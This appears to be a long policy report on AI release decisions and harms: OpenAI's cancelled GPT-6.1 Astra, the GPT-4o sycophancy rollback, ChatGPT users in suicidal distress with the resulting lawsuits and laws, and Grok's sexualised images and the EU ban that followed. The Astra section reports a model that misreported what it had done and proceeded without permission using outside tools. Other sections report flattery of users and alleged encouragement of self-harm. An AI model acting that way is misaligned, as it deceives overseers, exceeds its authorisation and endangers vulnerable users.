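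### The release that OpenAI stopped

Later in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release because of how the model behaved. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and finishing difficult tasks without help.

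In internal tests, however, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without permission. It sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

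In both cases, the model's fault was closely related to what made it attractive. The GPT-4o update pleased people partly by flattering them, and GPT-6.1 Astra finished more tasks partly by not stopping to ask. The testers in 2025 had only a feeling that something was off, but in 2026 OpenAI had tests for the fault itself, so Jain's staff could point to a measured decline from the previous model.

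The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI kept part of its first promise, because deception was one of the faults it had said would block a release. The harder part was to stop a release when testers are uneasy but the measurements look good, as happened in April 2025. This case did not test that part, because the model's measurements were bad. Commercial interests may also have made the decision easier, since businesses do not want a model that misreports its own work, whereas many users enjoy being flattered.

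Stopping the release delayed OpenAI by a few weeks. On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next models and includes a section on one kind of deception. Nobody can say how much harm the cancellation prevented, because there is no record of how an unreleased model would have affected the public.

### Who could say no

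OpenAI's formal rules for stopping a release in 2025 covered severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, but not a flattering personality like that of the GPT-4o update. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has not said which executive approved the GPT-4o update.

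It is also not public who made the final decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome, but neither fact shows that the safety staff could have stopped the release against the leaders' wishes. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's checks now also begin before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and public release. Jain similarly told reporters, when discussing GPT-6.1 Astra, that development should be safe whether a model stays inside the company or goes to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

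In both cases, OpenAI held the power to say no. People who also have to think about competitors and revenue can overrule a tester who objects. Giving safety staff a veto would help if they used it independently, but they would still work for the company.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could confirm the central fact, that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. The dates of the release and the rollback are also hard to dispute. The rest of the account depends on OpenAI's own statements. The company published no test scores and did not say how many people took part in the live trial, how many testers objected, or which dated version it restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identified the restored version as one from November 2024.

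OpenAI's account is still believable, because the company admitted overriding its own testers, which made it look bad, and because the explanation fits what users saw. But it is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and outsiders cannot establish, for example, how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed compared with the other changes.

Outsiders can check even less about GPT-6.1 Astra. They never had access to the model, and OpenAI's public explanation gave neither its scores nor the level it needed to reach. The cancellation also became public a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as Beaumont noted, when companies were under pressure to show that they took safety seriously. The timing does not make OpenAI's reasons false. Cancelling a finished product is an expensive way to gain good publicity, and OpenAI named specific faults. Still, the public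 cannot tell whether the model narrowly missed a strict standard or badly failed a lax one.

OpenAI could make such decisions easier to check without releasing the model. It could publish the required scores before testing, report the results whether or not it goes ahead with the release, and let the outside organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra repeat the decisive tests on cancelled models.

### The five facts

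| Fact | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|
| Checks before release | OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions and a small live trial. None measured sycophancy, although the company knew of the risk. |
| Harm | ChatGPT flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. |
| Who noticed first | Some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem before release. Afterwards users complained while OpenAI was monitoring the update, and it has not said which alerted it first. |
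| Time to notice and remedy | OpenAI recognised the problem two days after completing the release, eased it that night and restored the old version about two days later. |
| Cost and what remained | OpenAI lost the useful parts of the update and could not undo advice already given. The restored version had never passed a specific test for sycophancy. |

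## ChatGPT users in mental distress: harm that builds up over months

Users could tell from a single absurd answer that the April 2025 update flattered them, but the harm that Adam Raine's parents describe developed over more than half a year. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide two weeks before that update, after months of conversation with an earlier version of GPT-4o. His parents hold ChatGPT partly responsible, which OpenAI denies.

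### The Raine family's case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. According to their *Complaint* (2025), their son Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. They allege that it later gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him draft a farewell note. It also told him repeatedly to seek help.

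OpenAI's software scored Adam's messages for signs of self-harm. By his parents' count, it flagged 377 messages, with weekly flags rising from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 in April 2025. The parents say nobody at the company acted on the flags and the software never ended a conversation. They also allege that OpenAI uses such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do so for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If this is right, OpenAI was collecting the data it needed for monitoring but had no rule requiring anyone to respond to it.

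In its court response in November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT and had looked for information elsewhere. According to The Decoder, it also said that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get round its warnings. OpenAI blamed "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and noted that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same week, promised to treat such cases with care and respect.

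Adam's history is relevant to causation, because a court has to ask whether he would have died without ChatGPT, and the chat logs alone may not be enough to decide that. The argument about unforeseeable use is weaker, even as one of several alternative defenses, because OpenAI had estimated a month earlier that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of suicidal planning.

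The 100 referrals support both sides' arguments. They show that a safeguard worked, but also that the model repeatedly detected danger and continued the conversation. It is hard to say what it should have done instead. Ending the conversation might leave someone alone at the worst moment, while alerting a parent or the police exposes private thoughts and will sometimes be a mistake. But OpenAI could have decided in advance what the model should do after a user's twentieth warning.

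### What short tests can find

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post called *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked best in short, common exchanges. It said parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones.

That same day, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide (Fortune, 2025). The researchers put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, 100 times each. None of the three directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but their answers to medium-risk questions were inconsistent. The researchers asked each question on its own, so the study did not test how a chatbot responds to someone who has confided in it for months.

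Some failures did show up quickly. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as teenagers, and ChatGPT often gave a brief warning followed by harmful advice. OpenAI could have run the same test before release. But a short test can't show whether a person grows more attached to ChatGPT, withdraws from family or comes to believe a delusion.

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to measure slower effects in a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT daily and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They measured loneliness,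 time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The differences between the groups were modest. Voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and somewhat less dependence than open-ended ones. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever group they were in.

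Critics quote that last result, including the Florida Attorney General's Office in its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, but it is the one result that the random assignment does not support. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but let participants decide how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show what effect four weeks without one would have had.

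The trial was too small to detect the most serious harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be fewer than one person in a trial of 981. A trial would need about 34,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model had doubled that rate. It would also need heavier users, since the participants in this trial averaged only about five minutes a day.

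Newer studies mostly rely on young people's own reports. Florida's complaint cites a 2026 Florida Atlantic University study in which 13% of teenagers who used AI chatbots said they had come across suicidal messages and 15% said a chatbot had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. It also cites a Drexel University study of Reddit posts in which teenagers described disturbed sleep, trouble at school and failed attempts to stop using chatbots. Those posts came from people who already felt they relied too much on companion chatbots, so the study helps explain what dependence looks like but not how common it is. Neither study isolates the effect of ChatGPT.

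### How many users show signs of distress

The best available numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October. OpenAI gave only percentages. The table converts them into numbers of users, based on the 800 million weekly users cited the next day in Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

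| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The share of messages in the first row also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

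OpenAI produced these estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like, having outside clinicians review its definitions, and searching real conversations for matches. Its system wrongly flags some conversations and misses others, and when a condition is rare, even a low error rate distorts the total. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are truly at risk, and the system catches 800 of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,800 people, 999 of them by mistake, so the estimate would be almost twice the true number. OpenAI warned that its figures might change substantially as its methods improved.

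Even accurate figures would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the government's national survey, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis. Some may use ChatGPT because they are already unwell, and some may feel better afterwards. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to compare similar people who used different versions of the model, or none, over the same months.

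OpenAI also reported that an update of 3 October 2025 had cut undesirable answers in these conversations by 65 to 80% in real use, but it did not say how many remained. If 10% of answers had been undesirable before the update, a 65% cut would leave 3.5%. At mid-2025 volumes, ChatGPT received more than a million messages a day showing signs of suicidal thinking.

On a set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 27% of the time and the October version 92%. OpenAI wrote both the standards and the test, so these scores may overstate the improvement. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers in this area, though they disagreed in roughly a quarter of cases. OpenAI made most of this progress in about seven weeks, and could have made much of it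 before GPT-5's launch if it had built the test earlier. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that the company was still working on better measures of mental distress when it released GPT-5.

### Who knew, and when

| Date | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | A clinician | The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in a medical journal that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis |
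| August 2024 | OpenAI | Its safety report on GPT-4o described testers who wrote as if they had formed a bond with the model, and called for study over longer periods |
| October 2024 | A family | A mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | The trial with MIT linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence, and users emailed executives about strange, intense conversations |
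| April 2025 | The Raines | They found Adam's conversations on his phone after his death |
| June 2025 | Journalists | The New York Times described users whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | It published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of distress |

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the emails to executives first drew OpenAI's attention to the new behaviour. At that time the company was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not for psychological distress. The Raines' count of flagged messages doesn't contradict this, because software can score messages without anyone looking for a pattern in the scores.

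A psychiatrist had predicted this risk, and OpenAI had noted an early form of it three months after releasing GPT-4o. But nobody outside the company could tell how many people it affected. OpenAI's standard tests for new models already covered suicide and self-harm, but the company added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies only in October 2025, more than a year after its own report had called for further study.

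Families were in the worst position to notice the harm. Adam Raine's family lived with him and did not know what he was writing to ChatGPT, while an automated system at OpenAI had been scoring his messages for months.

### Why the developer may not look

Only OpenAI can compare millions of ChatGPT conversations, follow the same user for months and tell which version of the model wrote each answer. It already gives different versions to different groups of users in its live trials. If it also tracked signs of distress in those groups for several months, it could run the trial of 34,000 people per group with fewer than one in 10,000 of its users.

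User complaints are a poor guide to this harm. People objected to the flattery in the April update because they could see it, but someone whose delusion a chatbot confirms may be grateful to it. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that reacting to complaints and serious incidents is unlikely to be enough on its own in health care. Most of them work for Google, which sells AI products itself. They want developers to monitor actively, but warn that different organisations hold the data. OpenAI has the conversations, while hospitals and coroners know what happened to the patients, so OpenAI cannot tell whether a user who stops writing has recovered, lost interest or died.

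Measuring a harm also exposes a company to legal risk, because it can no longer claim ignorance in court and opponents can demand its analysis. Publishing the results is riskier still. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning made headlines within a day, while rivals that had published nothing drew no such attention. Privacy is a legitimate reason for restraint, since users may not want anyone to study their most private conversations, even by machine, but a company that already scans those conversations for other purposes can't easily make that argument.

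Authorities can remove part of this disadvantage by requiring the same information from every company. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children. The agency can issue such an order without waiting for a death or a lawsuit, though it may keep the answers confidential.

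### What lawsuits add

Liability does not require anyone to approve a product before release or monitor it afterward, but the company may have to pay if the product causes harm. The Raines make seven claims. Two allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. These are strict liability claims, which do not require proof that OpenAI was careless. Two more make the same allegations as negligence claims, which do require that proof. The rest concern wrongful death, the claims Adam himself could have brought, and unfair business practices.

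Courts have not settled whether such rules cover a conversation. The parents argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Courts developed that test for products such as cars and power tools, where engineers can show which part failed. A chatbot's answer also depends on what the user wrote, and it is unclear what an ordinary customer expects from a kind of product that is two years old.

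A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which can then be used in other cases. In March 2026 a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to produce an executive's journal and tens of millions of ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. The diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became public in a trial between the company and Elon Musk. Florida quotes it in its own complaint to argue that OpenAI's leaders were planning for profit as early as 2017.

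However, the documents often stay private. The same court had rejected most of another set of requests two months earlier. Companies can also settle before trial, as Character.AI and Google agreed to do in January 2026 with several families, including the family of the boy in Florida. The process is also hard on families. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial.

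The lawsuits are also moving slowly. In February 2026 a judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026), which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The judge halted all 12 cases until a trial judge could take over, so the families could not ask the court to enforce their requests for documents in the meantime. One of the cases concerns a woman whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoia, so the dispute already extends to people who never agreed to OpenAI's terms.

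A suit added to the group in May 2026 alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It expected them to join the same proceeding. By then, almost 14 months after the Raines sued, their case was still unresolved.

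### The states take a different route

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's attorney general accuses the company of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. The state says OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to families as safe while knowing of serious dangers. Less than two weeks after Florida sued, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states had demanded information from the company.

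Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, without good grounds, that its products were safe. They also accuse it of using agreeable, humanlike models to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

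Deception is easier to prove than causation. A state has to show only that OpenAI's public claims did not match what it knew or what the product did, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. This makes the internal documents even more important, and it lets a state bring a case despite the gap in the medical evidence. Deception claims are less useful for prevention, though, because a company can avoid them by advertising more cautiously without making the product any safer.

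OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Political or financial motives would not make the states' allegations untrue. Such motives are easy to suspect because all but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and the suits are modeled on litigation that had just won $942 million from Meta. Nine states are now suing in nine sets of courts, so OpenAI could face contradictory orders about one product.

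### Safeguards and new laws

OpenAI changed ChatGPT much faster than the courts moved. In September 2025 it began sending individual messages in sensitive conversations to models it considered more careful, according to a statement by Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, quoted by Willison (2025). It introduced parental controls the same month. By June 2026 it was estimating users' ages from their behaviour, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), and in August it launched a version for teenagers. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a way for adults to name a trusted contact.

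The suit and the press coverage probably sped up these steps, though OpenAI had started some of the work earlier. It is less clear how much the steps help. Florida objects that parents receive alerts only if their child's account is linked to theirs, and then only in limited situations. A teenager who is hiding distress from his parents, as Adam was, has little reason to agree to the link. Age estimation matters more because it reaches children whose parents do nothing, but it will get some of their ages wrong.

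User protests made it hard for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some of the people who fought hardest to keep GPT-4o were attached to it, and that attachment was part of the harm. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give humanlike answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. People use ChatGPT for much more than that, so OpenAI would struggle to claim the exemption.

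Under the California law, an operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise;
- keep and publish a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break;
- report each year, from July 2027, how often it referred users to crisis services.

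People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This is easier than suing under product liability law, because they can point to a specific duty the operator broke.

The law handles long sessions better than repeated use over months. Somebody who talks to a chatbot for an hour every night for six months will never see the three-hour reminder. The yearly report has a similar weakness. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, so the report would have counted his case as more than 100 instances of a safeguard working. A more useful report would include how many users kept returning in distress after repeated referrals, and whether that number rose or fell with each new model.

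California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed this one. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangerous behavior. Companies would have had to satisfy themselves before release that their chatbots met this standard. Newsom feared that the bill would amount to a ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can rule out such answers in every long conversation. Developers could, however, have met a requirement to test simulated conversations lasting weeks and publish the results.

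### The five facts

| Fact | ChatGPT users in distress |
|---|---|
| Checks before release | OpenAI tested answers about suicide and self-harm. It did not make emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies part of its standard tests until October 2025. |
| Harm | Families allege that months of conversation contributed to suicides and delusions. Research links heavy use to loneliness and dependence but has not shown that ChatGPT causes them. |
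| Who noticed first | A psychiatrist warned of delusions in 2023 and OpenAI noted signs of attachment in 2024. Users' emails, families and journalists brought the serious cases to light. |
| Time to notice and remedy | OpenAI published its first estimates 17 months after releasing GPT-4o. It added its main safeguards within about six weeks of the Raines' suit, which remains unresolved. |
| Cost and what remained | Users lost a model that some were attached to, and sensitive conversations now face more checks. OpenAI has not said how many undesirable answers remain, and no remedy can reverse a death. |

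## Grok's sexualised images and the ban that followed

The harm from Grok was public within days, whereas the distress of some ChatGPT users built up in private over months. Grok also mainly harmed people who were not using it.

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an American company founded by Elon Musk. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where users can call on Grok in a public post. Grok gained new picture-editing functions on X in late December 2025, according to iKNOW Politics' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. Users could ask Grok to alter a photo that somebody else had posted, and it would publish the result. Many asked it to undress women and girls.

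### How many images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that had tested ChatGPT with researchers posing as teenagers. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days from 29 December, and used AI to help sort them. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, and 101 of those images appeared to show children. Applying these rates to all the images gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Because the sample had so few images of children, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for that last figure.

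The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women among the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days. That is a lower share than the campaign group reported, but the group used a broad definition that included people of any sex in underwear or swimwear. The group also did not examine users' prompts, so its total does not separate altered photos of real people from images Grok generated from scratch.

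Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some sexualised images of children may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. Even if there were none, that would not contradict the estimate, because images did not have to show nudity to be counted.

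### From the first reports to the restrictions

By 2 January 2026, Reuters was reporting that sexualised images of women and minors were flooding X. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X met the deadline. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing such images on 7 January.

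X introduced its first restriction on 9 January, limiting image requests in public posts to paying subscribers, but anyone could still edit pictures in the separate Grok app. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. The two restrictions came 7 and 12 days after the Reuters report. At the average rate in the campaign group's estimate, Grok posted about 1.9 million sexualised images in the first 7 days after the report, including about 15,000 of children.

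When the restrictions began to work is less clear. Reuters reporters tested Grok again after the January changes, using photos of themselves and colleagues. They got sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 when they repeated the test later that month. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found such material on the platform. X had mostly stopped Grok from producing these images publicly by mid-January, but users could still generate them privately for longer.

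### A foreseeable risk left unchecked

Grok's sexualised images were a late-emerging risk in one sense, since the harm became visible only when many people used the function. But a risk that nobody could have foreseen differs from one that a developer could have foreseen and either did not check or checked and accepted. A fair test is whether a competent developer, using only what people knew before the release, could have named the misuse and found it with an affordable trial.

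The misuse was easy to anticipate. In 2019 an app called DeepNude altered photos of women to make them appear naked, and its maker withdrew it within days of the first press report. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift were viewed tens of millions of times on X itself. In August 2025 a reporter at The Verge found that Grok's new video tool, in its "spicy" mode, made topless clips of Swift without being asked for nudity.

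The problem would also have been easy to find. A tester could have uploaded a colleague's photo, with permission, and asked Grok to remove the clothes. A small random sample of outputs could also have revealed sexualised images of children. If 101 of every 20,000 images were of this kind, a sample of about 600 had a 95% chance of containing at least one. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer would need 300,000 conversations to have the same chance.

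xAI could not have known how many people would use Grok to make sexualised images. With earlier tools, users had to find a special site and upload a picture. X put the tool next to the photos and published the results, so each image showed other users what the tool could do. That may explain the numbers, but a developer does not need to predict 3 million images to decide that a function needs a safeguard. Monitoring is the natural remedy for a harm that nobody could foresee, but here an honest assessment before release would have been enough, provided that somebody had the authority and the will to act on it.

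### What X had assessed

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before they introduce a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. According to Vergnolle, X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual reports it had produced. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform a "low risk item". Across the reports, X treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access.

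Grok had been able to make images on X since 2024, which weakens any defence by X that an annual report cannot cover a function released after it. The extra assessment before a major new function is also meant to fill that gap. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into, among other things, whether X carried out this assessment and sent it to the authorities.

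A second possible defence is that Grok belongs to xAI and not to X. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission has yet to rule on this scholar's reading. If this defence succeeded, a platform could leave its riskiest function out of its assessment by placing it in a sister company.

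Less is public about xAI's own checks. According to internal documents reported by The Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, its team for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Plaintiffs in one lawsuit allege that the company lacked "industry-standard guardrails". The January results also suggest that xAI did not test this function seriously.

xAI has put responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was also defending itself against suits that blame the company. Both the user and the company can be responsible. A user who makes an illegal image breaks the law whatever the safeguards, but suing users one at a time cannot control a tool that makes hundreds of thousands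 of sexualised images a day.

### Blocks and investigations

| Who acted | First formal step in 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok between 10 and 16 January | All three had restored access by 1 February, after X promised safeguards |
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Open, with no findings |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | Open, with no decision |

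The blocks were the fastest response and took the authorities little effort, because they did not have to prove a breach first. As in Italy in 2023, ordinary users lost the service, and anyone with a foreign connection could get round the block. X announced its broader restriction four days after Indonesia acted and two days after Ofcom opened its case. The press, advertisers and several governments were all putting pressure on X that week, so nobody can say which of them led it to act.

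Ofcom could pursue X over images that spread on its network, but not xAI for building the tool that made them. The British Online Safety Act treats an AI image that a user shares on a social network like any other post. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites and it cannot generate pornography, as Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains. On 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert.

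In February and March, Ofcom audited X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled, which is closer to real monitoring than waiting for complaints. In October it reported that it had also found a fault in X's age checks. Under certain conditions, accounts that had not proved their age could still view pornography. X corrected this at once. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The regulator then dropped the children's duties from the case for the time being, without findings, to concentrate on illegal content, including whether X's risk assessment was "suitable and sufficient". If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to the greater of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue.

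The Commission's case has produced no public result after ten months. The 120 million euro fine X received in late 2025 was for other breaches of the Digital Services Act, and the EU accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The facts of the present case were unusually plain, and the central question is whether X submitted an assessment before it released the function. That should be among the quickest questions to answer, even in a careful investigation that gives X time to respond.

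### How the incident became a ban

Lawmakers moved faster than either regulator, partly by luck, because a suitable bill was already under negotiation when the images appeared. The Commission had presented that bill, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that national governments added a ban to their position at the last minute in March 2026, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill. The European Parliament also wanted a ban, with an exception for systems whose safety measures effectively stop users from making such images. The resulting law postponed the Act's high-risk duties and created a prohibition that took effect within five months.

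The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two practices to Article 5 of the AI Act, the list of what nobody may do with AI in the EU. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026:

- Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent.
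- Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, unless national law recognises a right to do so, for instance in a criminal investigation.

The ban prohibits providers from releasing a system intended to make such images. It also prohibits them from releasing a general system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and can be obtained without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or learns of from others.

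This second rule turns the lesson of Grok into law. Before release, a provider must ask what people will try and whether its safeguards will hold, and it cannot defend itself by saying that users broke its terms. The check is still a self-assessment, and the provider must correct reported misuse for as long as the product is in use. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse.

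They do not specify how effective the safeguards have to be. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If users made 100,000 such requests a day and the safeguards stopped 99% of them, the system would still produce 1,000 images a day. A provider might call that a sufficient reduction even though the people pictured would disagree.

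Testing whether a model will produce the worst material also carries a legal risk, because a successful test creates that material. Under the recitals, such testing is legitimate where national law provides a defence. In a country without a clear defence, a careful developer may hesitate to run the test that the ban calls for.

### Limits and objections

Many of the January images would probably remain lawful under point (ba), which does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are hidden and they are not engaged in sexually explicit activity. A humiliating edit that put a colleague in an ordinary bikini would usually not be covered, although other laws on privacy and image rights may help her. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies are also excluded. Lawmakers set these limits to protect free expression and legitimate uses such as medical images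 and virtual fitting rooms. The narrow definition is easier to enforce and to defend in court, but it leaves out much of what people objected to.

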